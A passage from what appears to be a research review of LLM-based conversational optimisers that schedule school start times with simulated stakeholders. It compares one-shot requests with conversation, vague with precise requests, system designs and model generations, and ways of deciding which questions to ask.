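| Send a one-shot request | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Send a one-shot request that shares everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Have a conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

A single request closed about a third of the gap between schedule A's average score and a perfect score, while a conversation closed more than four-fifths of it. Conversation did better for both vague and precise communicators. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but all 436 stakeholders share the same small scheduling problem, so the statistical tests cannot show that it would be as large on other problems.

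The third row addresses the objection that a stakeholder who expects a conversation may hold things back at first. Here the stakeholder was told that the system could reply only once and that the opening message had to contain every preference. Success rose by 9.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap between a one-shot request and a conversation.

One stakeholder, a transport coordinator, wanted the Muir pre-kindergarten to start earlier. In the ordinary one-shot test, the coordinator asked for an earlier start and mentioned other schools and transport without giving numbers. The scheduler moved Muir to 8:40, for a score of 0.80. When the coordinator had to share everything, they also asked to keep the peak under 2,050 students. The scheduler made that figure a limit and found a best schedule. Even then, the coordinator gave no limit for average change and did not indicate how much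 each wish mattered.

In conversation, 284 of the 436 simulated stakeholders (65.1 per cent) found a best schedule. The others all stopped before they ran out of messages, either because they were satisfied or because they saw no way to make progress, even though the published example of their instructions forbids stopping before utility is at its maximum. Some of them may therefore have failed because they weren't persistent enough.

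### The Ortega parent's utility at each step

The parent at Ortega, the pre-kindergarten, was among the 284 successes. We can use the utility table in the parent's instructions to calculate how much the parent liked each schedule.

| Schedule shown | Ortega's start time | Average change (minutes) | Peak load (students) | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 9:30 (0) | 8.5 (0.416) | 2,565 (0) | 0.416 | 0.56 |
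| Ortega at the earliest time | 7:50 (0.252) | 19.5 (0) | 2,453 (0.332) | 0.584 | 0.78 |
| Ortega at the middle time | 8:40 (0.126) | 11.5 (0.416) | 2,565 (0) | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| More change allowed elsewhere | 8:40 (0.126) | 14.5 (0) | 2,560 (0) | 0.126 | 0.17 |
| Schedule B | 9:30 (0) | 11.5 (0.416) | 2,453 (0.332) | 0.748 | 1.00 |

*The brackets show how much each feature adds to utility.*

Moving Ortega to 7:50 raised utility to 0.584, partly because the new schedule happened to bring the peak under 2,500, which the parent had not mentioned. The compromise of 8:40 then reduced the average change as requested, but raised the peak to 2,565 and slightly lowered utility.

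When the parent asked for a couple of options with a lower peak, the scheduler presented the same timetable as both options. That timetable missed both of the parent's thresholds and had by far the lowest utility of any schedule in the conversation.

By this point, no schedule with an early start at Ortega could have helped. Moving Ortega to 7:50 adds eight minutes to the smallest possible average change of 8.5, which breaks the parent's limit of 11.5, so utility cannot exceed 0.584. Moving it to 8:40 adds three minutes, which reaches the limit and leaves no room for the changes needed to bring the peak under 2,500, so utility cannot exceed 0.542. The parent had already seen a schedule that reached each of these maximums. The scheduler's false claim that more flexibility would not lower the peak therefore did no harm here. The schedules it overlooked, with Ortega at 8:40 and a peak as low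 as 2,227 students for 19.5 minutes of change, would have given a utility of only 0.458.

The parent's last request led to schedule B, the only one of the 59,049 that meets both district-wide thresholds. Schedule B leaves Ortega at 9:30, the time the parent objected to in the first message. If the scheduler had acted on that message alone, it would have moved Ortega earlier and ruled out the best schedule.

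In the transcript, the rich feedback tool listed the wishes that each schedule satisfied, and each of the parent's complaints was about a district-wide wish that the latest schedule failed, although the parent seems to discover these concerns one after another. The instructions also gave the highest attainable utility as 0.748, and the only numbers in the table that add up to this are 0.416 for stability and 0.332 for the peak. The parent could therefore have worked out before the conversation began that the best schedule would leave Ortega at 9:30. It probably asked for an early start because its character description put that wish first, even though the wish had the smallest weight.

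### Discovery or repeated attempts

Drossman and colleagues interpret the gap between one-shot requests and conversations as genuine preference discovery, because it remained wide when stakeholders had to share everything at once. But their simulated stakeholders had fixed utility tables from the start. During a conversation, such a stakeholder can learn which wishes are compatible, and the system can learn what the stakeholder wants. Both are useful, but neither shows a person forming a new preference.

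The scoring also gives conversations an advantage. If the stakeholder sees schedules s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the score is

the largest of U(s₀), U(s₁), …, U(sₙ), divided by U*

which can rise as the conversation goes on but never fall. When the Ortega parent was looking at the two identical options, the best score so far was still 0.78. This is a reasonable rule if people can go back to an earlier schedule, but it means that extra attempts help even when they teach nobody anything.

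A rough calculation shows how much extra attempts alone could raise the success rate. If every new schedule had the same 16.7 per cent chance of success as the reply to a one-shot request, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in six attempts would be 1 − 0.833⁶, or about 67 per cent. The real conversations lasted 6.5 turns on average and succeeded 65.1 per cent of the time. However, real attempts are not independent. A stakeholder whose first request fails is likely to be harder to satisfy, and repeating the same request would usually return the same schedule, so repetition without any learning would do worse than this calculation suggests.

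The researchers constructed each stakeholder so that its best schedule is one of about 20 for its school. A program could print all 20 and let the stakeholder apply the feedback tool to each, which would succeed every time without dialogue. A stakeholder who checked only six, chosen at random, would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The scheduler ran its solver about six times per conversation and succeeded more than twice as often, which suggests that the stakeholders' comments guided the search. To find out how much the comments helped, researchers would need to test stakeholders who see several schedules but cannot comment on them.

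Even a system that understood every request perfectly might need several attempts. Ceyhan defines an ideal translator as one that satisfies

the highest U(s(u)) over all possible requests u = the highest U(s) that any available scalarisation can reach

where s(u) is the solution that the system returns for request u. This guarantees that some request leads to the best reachable solution, but not that the stakeholder will think of it first. Ceyhan's simulated stakeholders, who had to learn their preferences from scores, came closer to discovery, and they too did better with more rounds.

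Part of the result seems to depend on how well a language model plays the stakeholder. With the four-function scheduler, stakeholders succeeded in 73 per cent of conversations with rich feedback and 57 per cent with binary feedback. Both groups had the same utility tables, so those with binary feedback could have worked out for themselves which wishes a schedule failed. The 16-point gap came from giving the other group a tool that did this for them.

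Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) accept in *Ask Before You Optimize* that conversation led to better solutions than one-shot requests in the school experiment. But they point out that such studies do not isolate what the interaction contributes. In particular, a good final schedule does not show whether the system obtained the requirements missing from the opening request.

### When one message contains everything

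The school experiment has no condition in which the scheduler receives the complete utility table in its first message. Adding one would show how many one-shot failures come from missing information and how many from the scheduler's mistakes. A program given the table could always find the best schedule by checking all 59,049.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran a similar comparison in six other tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic problems. They gave 15 language models either a complete instruction or the same instruction in pieces, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per message. For example, the user might first ask how long someone will take to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs they can make in an hour and how many melt. Average performance was about 90 per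 cent with the complete instruction and 65 per cent with the pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

Conversation did harm in these tests but helped a great deal in the school experiment. The results are compatible because Laban and colleagues kept the total information the same, while the school stakeholders revealed more in a conversation than in one message. A stakeholder who can write down all their thresholds and priorities might therefore do better to send them at once, but a conversation can help someone whose first request is incomplete to add to it.

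Much of the harm came from models that guessed missing details, proposed an answer too early and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it. The school scheduler is partly protected against this because it stores requests as weights, fixed times and limits in the optimisation problem, and gets a summary of them whenever it makes a change. It therefore depends less on the language model's handling of earlier messages. It can still draw a wrong conclusion from its own limits, as it did in its reply to the Ortega parent.

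*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, and less to a lack of ability in the models. It criticises the simulated users in the earlier experiments as passive because they did not correct the models' wrong assumptions. A component that rewrote users' messages to make their intentions explicit restored much of the lost performance. The school stakeholders, by contrast, evaluated every new schedule and objected to what they disliked. The benefit of conversation may depend on such objections, which a busy or deferential parent might not make.

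### Four ways to build the scheduler

The success rate also depends on which tasks the language model has to do itself. Drossman and colleagues tested four designs with the same 436 sets of preferences and communication styles, using GPT-4.1 throughout.

| Design | Average score | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot: writes Python code, with no background on the problem | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
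| Adds background and a basic model, which the chatbot edits in Julia code | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| Also turns the solver's output into a readable timetable | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| Replaces free-form code with the four functions | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The general chatbot stands in for an ordinary AI assistant. The stakeholder has to explain the schools and the objectives to it, as well as their own wishes. The chatbot often tried out schedules one by one instead of formulating an optimisation problem. This can work reasonably well with ten schools, but with hundreds it would cover almost none of the possible schedules.

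The largest improvement, nearly 19 percentage points, came at the step that added background information. That step also changed the programming language, moved the running of the solver to a separate program, and no longer required the stakeholders to describe the problem, so the improvement can only be attributed to all these changes together.

Giving the language model a readable timetable instead of the solver's raw output added almost five points, because the model sometimes misread the raw output. That output consists of entries such as x(3,2) = 1, which means that McCoppin, the third school on the list, starts at the second time, 8:40. When the model misread these entries, it presented a timetable that the solver had not produced. The stakeholder then reacted to the wrong timetable, and the model used that reaction to change the problem.

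The four functions added another ten points. One conversation with the code-writing version illustrates why. A simulated principal of Everett Middle School wanted a later start for Everett and a lower peak. The system offered to leave some schools without a start time, to illustrate how tight the timetable was, and the principal agreed to continue. For McCoppin, the system then replaced the rule

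x(McCoppin, 7:50) + x(McCoppin, 8:40) + x(McCoppin, 9:30) = 1

with

x(McCoppin, 7:50) + x(McCoppin, 8:40) + x(McCoppin, 9:30) ≤ 1

All three values could now be 0, which allowed the solver to omit a school with 225 riders from the timetable. The solver accepted the code as valid, and a principal who cannot read Julia would have no reason to suspect it.

The same conversation contained a numbering error. Julia counts from one, and the system did too for McCoppin, but it counted from zero for Everett. Everett is seventh on the list, so the system numbered it 6, which in Julia refers to Galileo High School. A restriction meant for Everett's 709 riders would apply to Galileo's 1,851.

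In a conversation with the same stakeholder, the version with four functions could not make either error, because it refers to schools by name and cannot remove the rule that each one gets a start time. When the principal asked for less disruption with Everett still at 9:30, it correctly replied that the average change could not go below 16 minutes (the minimum is 16.5). It then offered to relax the limit, try 8:40 for Everett or protect some schools from change.

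Functions make each step valid, but they don't ensure that the system takes the right steps. Over a third of conversations with the best design still ended without a best schedule. The functions let the system produce any of the 59,049 schedules by fixing all ten start times, but it still had to find out which one the stakeholder wanted.

### Results across model generations

Drossman and colleagues repeated the comparison between the general chatbot and the four-function scheduler with an older and a newer language model.

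| Language model | Success rate, general chatbot | Success rate, four functions | Average scores (chatbot, functions) | Solver runs per conversation, four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 34.4% | 0.61, 0.83 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 65.1% | 0.81, 0.93 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7% | 63.3% | 0.88, 0.93 | 13.4 |

Both designs improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, the general chatbot continued to improve but the four-function scheduler did not, so the difference in success rates narrowed from 34 to 19 percentage points. The general chatbot with GPT-5 still succeeded less often than the four-function scheduler with GPT-4.1.

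The researchers suggest that the scheduler stopped improving because they had written its instructions and functions for GPT-4.1. Stakeholders who gave up early may also have limited what any scheduler could achieve. GPT-5 ran the solver more than twice as often without more success. This is weak evidence against the idea that the number of attempts alone explains the results, because the stakeholder may not have seen every schedule that the solver returned.

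None of these models is current. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). It also plans to shut down developers' access to GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, in April 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model as its replacement. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the school experiment with newer models, so the success rate of today's systems may differ from 65.1 per cent. How much conversation improves on one-shot requests is even less certain, because that comparison used only GPT-4.1.

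An experiment with a more recent model suggests such upgrades can matter a lot when the system has to write code. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to turn incomplete descriptions into optimisation programs. Their system asked a simulated user for missing numbers and received exact values. On the datasets where they tried a weaker model for the translation, the share of problems with the correct objective value fell by 28 to 55 percentage points. That drop was far larger than any effect they could attribute to asking the questions in a better order. Current general chatbots may therefore have closed more of the gap with the four-function scheduler, whose language model doesn't write code.

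Ten schools are also an easy case for a general chatbot, because a short program can check every schedule. Drossman and colleagues expect both conversation and specialised functions to matter more in larger problems, where checking every solution is impossible. This seems likely for specialised functions, but it is less clear for conversation, because more possible solutions also leave more ways to miss the best one. Conversations of ordinary length rarely found the best solution in Ceyhan's three-objective problems, but those experiments had no one-shot condition, so they cannot show whether conversation's advantage grew or shrank.

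## Does it matter whether requests are vague or precise?

Half of the 436 simulated stakeholders in the school experiment were vague communicators, and half were precise. Drossman and colleagues told the vague ones to use qualitative words and avoid numbers, direct instructions and firm limits. A vague stakeholder might say the peak is "still feeling a bit too high". The researchers told the precise ones to name targets and state what they would accept, as in "keep the student load below 2,100".

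Vague and precise stakeholders had the same 109 utility functions, and the vague ones could also see their exact thresholds. The Ortega parent, for example, was a vague communicator who had limits of 2,500 students and 11.5 minutes but never mentioned either figure. Any difference between the styles must therefore come from how stakeholders expressed their preferences and how the system responded.

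Other researchers use "vague" differently. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), a language model makes precise requests vague by generalising their details, so that they give only part of the information needed. In the school experiment, a vague stakeholder could raise every wish but could not say how much of anything would be enough.

### Success by style

These are the success rates with the four-function scheduler, for 218 stakeholders of each style:

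| What the stakeholder could do | Vague | Precise | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a one-shot request | 15.6% | 17.9% | 2.3 |
| Send a one-shot request that shares everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 14.2 |
| Have a conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 16.5 |

Precision made almost no difference to whether an ordinary one-shot request worked. It worked for 39 precise stakeholders and 34 vague ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both vague and precise opening requests usually left out some of what the stakeholder wanted. Many stakeholders began with their own school's start time. Only three start times are possible, so "as early as possible" is as exact as "7:50".

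When stakeholders had to share everything in one message, success rose by 15.6 points for precise stakeholders but only 3.7 for vague ones. A vague stakeholder who mentions all three wishes still leaves the scheduler to guess two thresholds.

Conversation helped both vague and precise communicators, and it made far more difference than precision did. Vague communicators who could have a conversation reached their best schedule much more often than precise ones who had to put everything in one message (56.9 against 33.5 per cent). Average scores in conversation were close, at 0.91 for vague communicators and 0.95 for precise ones. Vague communicators missed their best schedule more often, but we can work out from these figures that those who missed it scored about 0.8 on average in both groups.

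### Detailed feedback narrowed the gap for one system

The effect of style also depended on the feedback tool and the design of the system. The results below are for full conversations with GPT-4.1.

| System | Feedback on each schedule | Success, vague | Success, precise | Turns, vague | Turns, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four functions | Best or not | 44.0% | 70.6% | 8.52 | 6.11 |
| Four functions | Detailed | 69.7% | 76.1% | 6.17 | 5.29 |
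| Code, with background and readable timetable | Best or not | 42.2% | 53.2% | 7.36 | 6.06 |
| Code, with background and readable timetable | Detailed | 56.0% | 67.9% | 5.96 | 5.00 |
| Code, with background | Best or not | 35.8% | 49.5% | 8.20 | 6.05 |
| Code, with background | Detailed | 52.3% | 63.3% | 6.31 | 4.67 |
| General chatbot | Best or not | 24.8% | 32.1% | 10.74 | 8.74 |
| General chatbot | Detailed | 37.6% | 31.1% | 8.83 | 7.04 |

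With the four-function scheduler, the gap between vague and precise communicators was 26.6 points when the tool told stakeholders only whether a schedule was their best. It shrank to 6.4 points when the tool also listed the wishes that the schedule satisfied. Vague communicators with detailed feedback did about as well as precise ones without it.

A possible reason is the scheduler's rule that a new cap must rule out the current schedule. Because of this rule, a stakeholder who keeps complaining about the peak can lower it step by step without naming a number. From schedule A, three such complaints could lead to B, then C, then D. This works only if the complaints are about the right objective, and detailed feedback makes that easier. A precise communicator who asks for a peak under 2,000 can get D in one step, which would help explain why precise communicators needed fewer turns.

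The gap did not narrow in the same way for the two code-writing systems that had background on the problem. It went from 11.0 points with simple feedback to 11.9 with detailed feedback for one, and from 13.7 to 11.0 for the other. The general chatbot even did slightly better with vague communicators when feedback was detailed.

But each percentage in the table comes from only 109 conversations, so the gap between any two has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 or 13 points. The gap of 26.6 points is well outside it, but the gap of 6.4 is not. The general chatbot's reversal is a difference of seven conversations, 41 successes against 34, and could easily be chance. With both kinds of feedback combined, it succeeded with 68 vague communicators and 69 precise ones. Perhaps its other weaknesses mattered so much that the wording of requests made little difference.

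The narrowing from 26.6 to 6.4 points is a change of about 20, with a margin of about 17, so it is probably real for the four-function scheduler. But the results cannot establish that the code-writing systems behave differently, because that comparison has an even wider margin.

These margins treat every conversation as independent, but the same 109 utility functions recur in every row. Comparing each vague stakeholder with its precise counterpart could therefore give a sharper answer. Drossman and colleagues have published the transcripts, so other researchers could make this comparison, but it would not show whether the results hold for other scheduling problems or other kinds of vagueness.

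Precise communicators had shorter conversations in all eight comparisons. That isn't always a benefit, because a conversation also ends when the stakeholder gives up. With the general chatbot, precise communicators finished almost two turns sooner but succeeded no more often overall.

### A number can become a limit, but a phrase needs a guess

The scheduler could turn the Muir coordinator's figure of 2,050 students into a cap without interpreting it. Language models are fairly good at respecting stated limits. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 281 travel-planning tasks in which simulated users stated firm requirements and asked for the best plan, such as the cheapest. The leading models met all the requirements in 70 to 90 per cent of tasks, but found a plan close to the best in only 20 to 60 per cent. The models had to search for hotels and flights themselves, and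 Qin and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to too little searching. A solver should avoid much of that problem once the language model has set the right goal.

With a vague phrase, the language model has to choose the size of the change. Suppose a coordinator looking at schedule A, with its peak of 2,565 students, asks for the peak to be "a bit lower". The system sets a cap and finds the least disruptive schedule that meets it:

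| Reading of "a bit lower" | Cap on the peak | Schedule | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent lower | 2,462 students | B | 11.5 minutes |
| 5 per cent lower | 2,436 students | C | 14.5 minutes |
| 10 per cent lower | 2,308 students | D | 16.5 minutes |

All three readings are reasonable, but each produces a different timetable. The coordinator sees only one timetable and may conclude that a slightly lower peak requires 16.5 minutes of change.

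The Ortega parent's conversation contains a guess of this kind. When the parent asked to take "a little of the sting" out of an average change of 19.5 minutes, the scheduler tried only for an average of about 12 minutes before suggesting a later start for Ortega. It could have made a smaller improvement by keeping Ortega at 7:50 and every other school as close as possible to its current time, which gives an average of 16.5 minutes, though with a peak of 2,964 students.

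The guess happened to suit this parent, whose hidden limit was 11.5 minutes. A parent who wanted only a little less disruption would have lost the early start unnecessarily.

A precise request can also mislead, because it may cover only part of what matters. The Muir coordinator set no limit on average change, so the solver could disrupt as many schools as necessary. Words that sound exact can mislead too, as when Ceyhan's system turned "minimise" into a weighted sum.

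Missing numbers may not be the only reason that vague communicators did worse. They were also instructed to avoid directives and to make requests conditional, for example on costs not rising too much. *Lost in the Request* (2026) gave AI assistants the same task in different styles. Indirect requests lowered performance most consistently, and when the assistant had to act, the main effect of indirect and formal requests was that it completed fewer of the necessary actions. A school scheduler might likewise treat "I wonder whether earlier could work" as a remark and not run the solver. To separate the effect of indirectness from that of missing numbers, researchers would need some stakeholders who make direct requests without numbers and others who make indirect requests with exact figures.

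### All-or-nothing preferences favour people who quote numbers

The all-or-nothing thresholds in the school experiment gave precise communicators an advantage. A single number fully describes a stakeholder's preference about the peak, and the scheduler has a function that turns that number into a cap.

Many preferences have no such number. Take a coordinator who would always accept one more minute of average change for 50 fewer students at the peak. With load in hundreds of students, that means minimising 2 × load + change:

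| Schedule | Peak load (students) | Average change (minutes) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,565 | 8.5 | 59.8 |
| B | 2,453 | 11.5 | 60.6 |
| C | 2,322 | 14.5 | 60.9 |
| D | 1,987 | 16.5 | 56.2 |

This coordinator likes D best. If they ask for a peak under 2,500, the least disruptive schedule that meets this limit is B, which they like less than the schedule they started with. A vaguer request to lower the peak as far as is sensible might have led to D. The precise statement that would work is the rate of 50 students a minute, but people find such rates hard to give, as trade-off questions have shown.

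Some real preferences have thresholds. A district with a fixed number of buses may be able to carry at most 2,500 students at once. But where preferences change gradually, precise requests could help less than they did in the school experiment, or even work less well than vague ones. Ceyhan's tests used utility functions without thresholds but did not compare communication styles.

### How language models turn "slightly" into a number

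Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured the guesses directly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how an imaginary team of architects divided its time between three tasks. Tabach told it that the architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, testing ten such words with 30 runs for each.

When the instruction did not mention the current share of time, the ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50 per cent in every run. "Drastically" and "dramatically" typically produced 70 per cent. "Moderately" produced 45 per cent, a lower figure than "slightly" did. When the instruction contained an exact figure, the model reproduced it.

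The words mattered less once the model knew the current share and that share was already high:

| Current share of time | Effect of the word |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 per cent | Strong words typically led to a share about 40 points higher than weak ones |
| 50 per cent | The difference fell to 5 points |
| 75 per cent | All ten words typically led to 80 per cent |
| 89 per cent | Weak words led to small increases; "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no change in any run |

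When the share was already 89 per cent, "drastically" was an exception among the strong words, usually raising the share to about 91 per cent. Tabach suggests that the model treated the word as meaning "as much as possible", a request it could still meet.

Something similar could happen in the school problem, where the scheduler always has the current peak and average change. A parent who moves from "a bit lower" to "substantially lower" expects a bigger change, but might get the same cap or a reply that nothing can be done. However, Tabach tested one small model on one task and did not compare it with people, who may also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same. The experiment also did not include an instruction without a degree word, so 50 per cent may be the model's default response to a request for more.

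Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to give a number from 0 to 100 for eleven expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Even the human average is a poor guide to what someone means by "possible", because some people take it to mean nearly 0 and others nearly 50. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent from one run to the next, but their numbers were still generally higher than people's.

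Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn its own word back into a number. GPT-4.1, the model used in most of the school experiments, missed the original number by 6.7 points on average. The four worst models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A small error shows that a model interprets its own words consistently, but it may still interpret them differently from the person using it.

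In the school experiment, GPT-4.1 played both the stakeholder and the scheduler. When the stakeholder called a peak "a bit too high", the scheduler probably interpreted "a bit" in much the same way. A person and a language model may differ more, so the experiment could understate the disadvantage of vague requests.

Language models handle the order of verbal judgements better than their size. *IDEA* (2026) reports a test of models on 7,680 pairs of situations, where one situation had all the favourable factors of the other and at least one more. The models rated the probability of an outcome on a seven-step verbal scale, and their answers were in a consistent order for 87.6 per cent of pairs. An optimiser can therefore rely more on "lower than this one" than on "substantially lower", because the first phrase gives a direction and a definite starting point.

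### People may judge better in words and communicate better in numbers

The Russian researcher Oleg Larichev developed verbal decision analysis, a family of methods that rely only on judgements people can make reliably. People are poor at estimating exact quantities and at comparing things that are close in value. In these methods, each objective therefore has a few grades defined in words, and people say which of two descriptions is better without saying by how much. Supporters cite a case in which experts rating applicants agreed more closely when using a few verbal grades than when using a scale from 1 to 10.

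Larichev's method ZAPROS uses such comparisons to build a ranking rule before the real options are known. Suppose the transport coordinator grades crowding as light, noticeable or heavy, and disruption as small, moderate or large. Starting from an ideal timetable with light crowding and small disruption, the coordinator ranks four possible faults from mildest to worst:

1. noticeable crowding
2. moderate disruption
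3. large disruption
4. heavy crowding

If schedule A has heavy crowding and small disruption, and D has light crowding and large disruption, this ranking puts D ahead of A. If B has noticeable crowding and moderate disruption, B and D stay unranked relative to each other, because the ranking does not establish whether B's two mild faults are worse than D's one large fault. The method avoids inventing a number, but it sometimes gives no answer.

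The words in ZAPROS are much less vague than ordinary conversation because the coordinator has a definition for each grade. A conversational optimiser usually has no such definitions and must still give the solver a number. Verbal decision analysis therefore supports letting people judge in words, but it does not show how to translate those words into a cap. The software in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment had the same problem when it converted "strongly more important" into a ratio.

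Some experiments on uncertainty also favour verbal judgement. In *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (2013), people's judgements interfered least with their other mental work when they could answer in words. Verbal answers also reduced two common biases: adjusting too little to new evidence and failing to expect more ordinary results after extreme ones.

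Numbers work better than words when someone else has to understand the judgement. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on a standard scheme that assigns a range of numbers to each probability phrase. When people saw numbers, with or without words, their interpretations matched the scheme better than when they saw words alone, and they were better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

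But words can convey a recommendation that numbers leave out. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numerical ones did the opposite. Similarly, a parent who calls a peak "still too high" makes clear that the schedule needs to change, which "2,565 students" alone would not.

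These findings are about probabilities, so they may not carry over fully to trade-offs. They do suggest letting the stakeholder react in words and having the system show how it interpreted them numerically, such as "I took 'a bit lower' to mean at most 2,462 students". The stakeholder can then correct the number without having to come up with it first.

### Has the message changed, or the preference?

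The stakeholders in the school experiment had fixed utility tables, so the experiment could detect only differences in how well preferences were communicated. But many real people speak vaguely because they have no threshold in mind, and telling them to be precise may lead them to make one up.

When someone states a preference as a number, it may differ from the preference they would reveal by choosing between options. In the road-safety experiment, people's choices and the numbers they filled in implied opposite priorities. Similarly, a transport coordinator might prefer schedule A when comparing A and B side by side, but answer "2,500" when asked for the highest acceptable peak. A system that applies this answer exactly, as a cap, will return B, even though the coordinator would have chosen A.

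Real requests also mix vague and precise wording. A principal might name an exact time for their own school, say nothing about the peak and object to "too much upheaval" elsewhere. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives an example in which a human customer revealed information in short pieces, while a simulated one gave most of the details at the start in polished sentences.

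An experiment with people could separate the effect of request style on what they want from its effect on how well the system understands them. Researchers would randomly assign stakeholders to make requests in words or in numbers, then ask everyone to rank schedules A to D without commentary from the system. If the two groups ranked the schedules differently, the style of request would have changed what people wanted. If their rankings were alike but one group's conversations ended with lower-ranked schedules, the system would have understood that group less well.

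## What should the system ask, and when should it stop asking?

When a coordinator asks for the peak to be "a bit lower", the system can guess a limit, ask how much lower would be enough, or show a schedule and wait for a reaction. A guess takes none of the coordinator's time but may be wrong. Answering a question or studying a schedule takes some time, which is worthwhile only if the coordinator's response could lead to a better decision.

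### Missing facts and unknown trade-offs

A direct question suits a missing fact, but a choice between schedules may work better for a trade-off. Suppose a bus serving a 7:50 school cannot get back in time for an 8:40 one. Somebody at the district knows this fact, and a timetable that ignores it may be unusable, however well it suits people's preferences. Deciding how many minutes of change to accept for a hundred fewer students at the peak is a trade-off. Nobody can look up the answer, and the coordinator may not have one until they see some schedules.

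A missing fact usually changes which solutions are feasible or how they perform on the objectives, while a trade-off changes only the utility function.

The system doesn't need to ask about every gap. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who describes a budget as "approximately 80". The vague wording is a sign that the figure may be wrong, but it doesn't reveal the right one. If another sentence in the description gives the exact total, the system can correct the budget without asking. It needs to ask only when several corrections are plausible and nothing in the description settles which is right.

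### The value of information

Decision theorists have had a rule for choosing questions since the 1960s. A question is worth asking if it is likely to improve the decision by more than it costs to answer:

net value of a question = expected utility of the best decision after the answer − expected utility of the best decision now − cost of asking

The answer isn't known in advance, so the system averages the first term over the possible answers, weighting each by how likely it is.

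Suppose that only schedules A and D are available, and the system is unsure which of two weightings describes the coordinator. With straight-line ratings, the utilities out of 100 are:

| Coordinator's weighting | Probability | Schedule A | Schedule D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on stability, 30% on peak load | 0.6 | 70 | 30 |
| 30% on stability, 70% on peak load | 0.4 | 30 | 70 |
| Expected utility | | 54 | 46 |

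If the system doesn't ask, it should choose A, which has an expected utility of 54. If it asks which objective matters more and gets a reliable answer, it can choose the right schedule either way, for a utility of 70. The answer is therefore worth 16 points. If the coordinator's effort in answering is equivalent to losing 5 points, the net value is 11 and the system should ask.

The value of asking falls if the answer is unreliable. If the coordinator's answer matches their true weighting only 80 per cent of the time, the expected utility after asking is 62, so the net value is 3. The value also falls as the system becomes more confident. If the probability of the first weighting were 0.95, A would already have an expected utility of 68. Even a perfect answer would then add only 2 points, too few to justify asking.

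A question can also resolve a lot of uncertainty without being useful. If the two possible weightings put 70 and 55 per cent on stability, schedule A is better under both, so the answer can't change the decision.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it goes through the possible answers, estimates how each would change those probabilities, and works out which action would then be best. It asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when no question has a positive net value. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice to keep the calculation manageable.

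The researchers tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough. It matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike a confidence threshold, it allows more questions when a mistake would be more serious.

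However, the rule led the system to ask too many questions when the penalty per question was high. In one set of tests with Gemini, it beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties but lost at the two highest. At the highest penalty, never asking scored 0 and the rule scored −0.96. With a perfect calculation, the system would not have asked any questions, so the model must have overestimated what the answers were worth.

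Another weakness is that the rule considers one question at a time. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that the best sequence of questions is very difficult to compute, so methods usually look only one question ahead. They can miss facts that matter only in combination. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a door-to-door ride service with two vehicles and a 25-minute limit on each ride. Adding only this limit to the planner's records doesn't change the best plan, but adding it after the other missing facts does. A system looking one question ahead could therefore dismiss the limit at the start.

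### GATE: asking without a calculation

Many systems skip the calculation and let the language model decide what to ask. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced an influential version called GATE (generative active task elicitation). It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a short description of the task and the conversation so far.
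2. It asks a question that should be informative but easy to answer.
3. The person answers in as much detail as they like, and the process repeats.
4. The language model reads the whole conversation and predicts what the person would decide in new cases.

The researchers tried three kinds of question. An open question might be about the person's hobbies and why they enjoy them. A yes-or-no question might be whether they like articles about health. In the third kind, the person is shown an invented example, such as an article, and asked whether they would want to read it.

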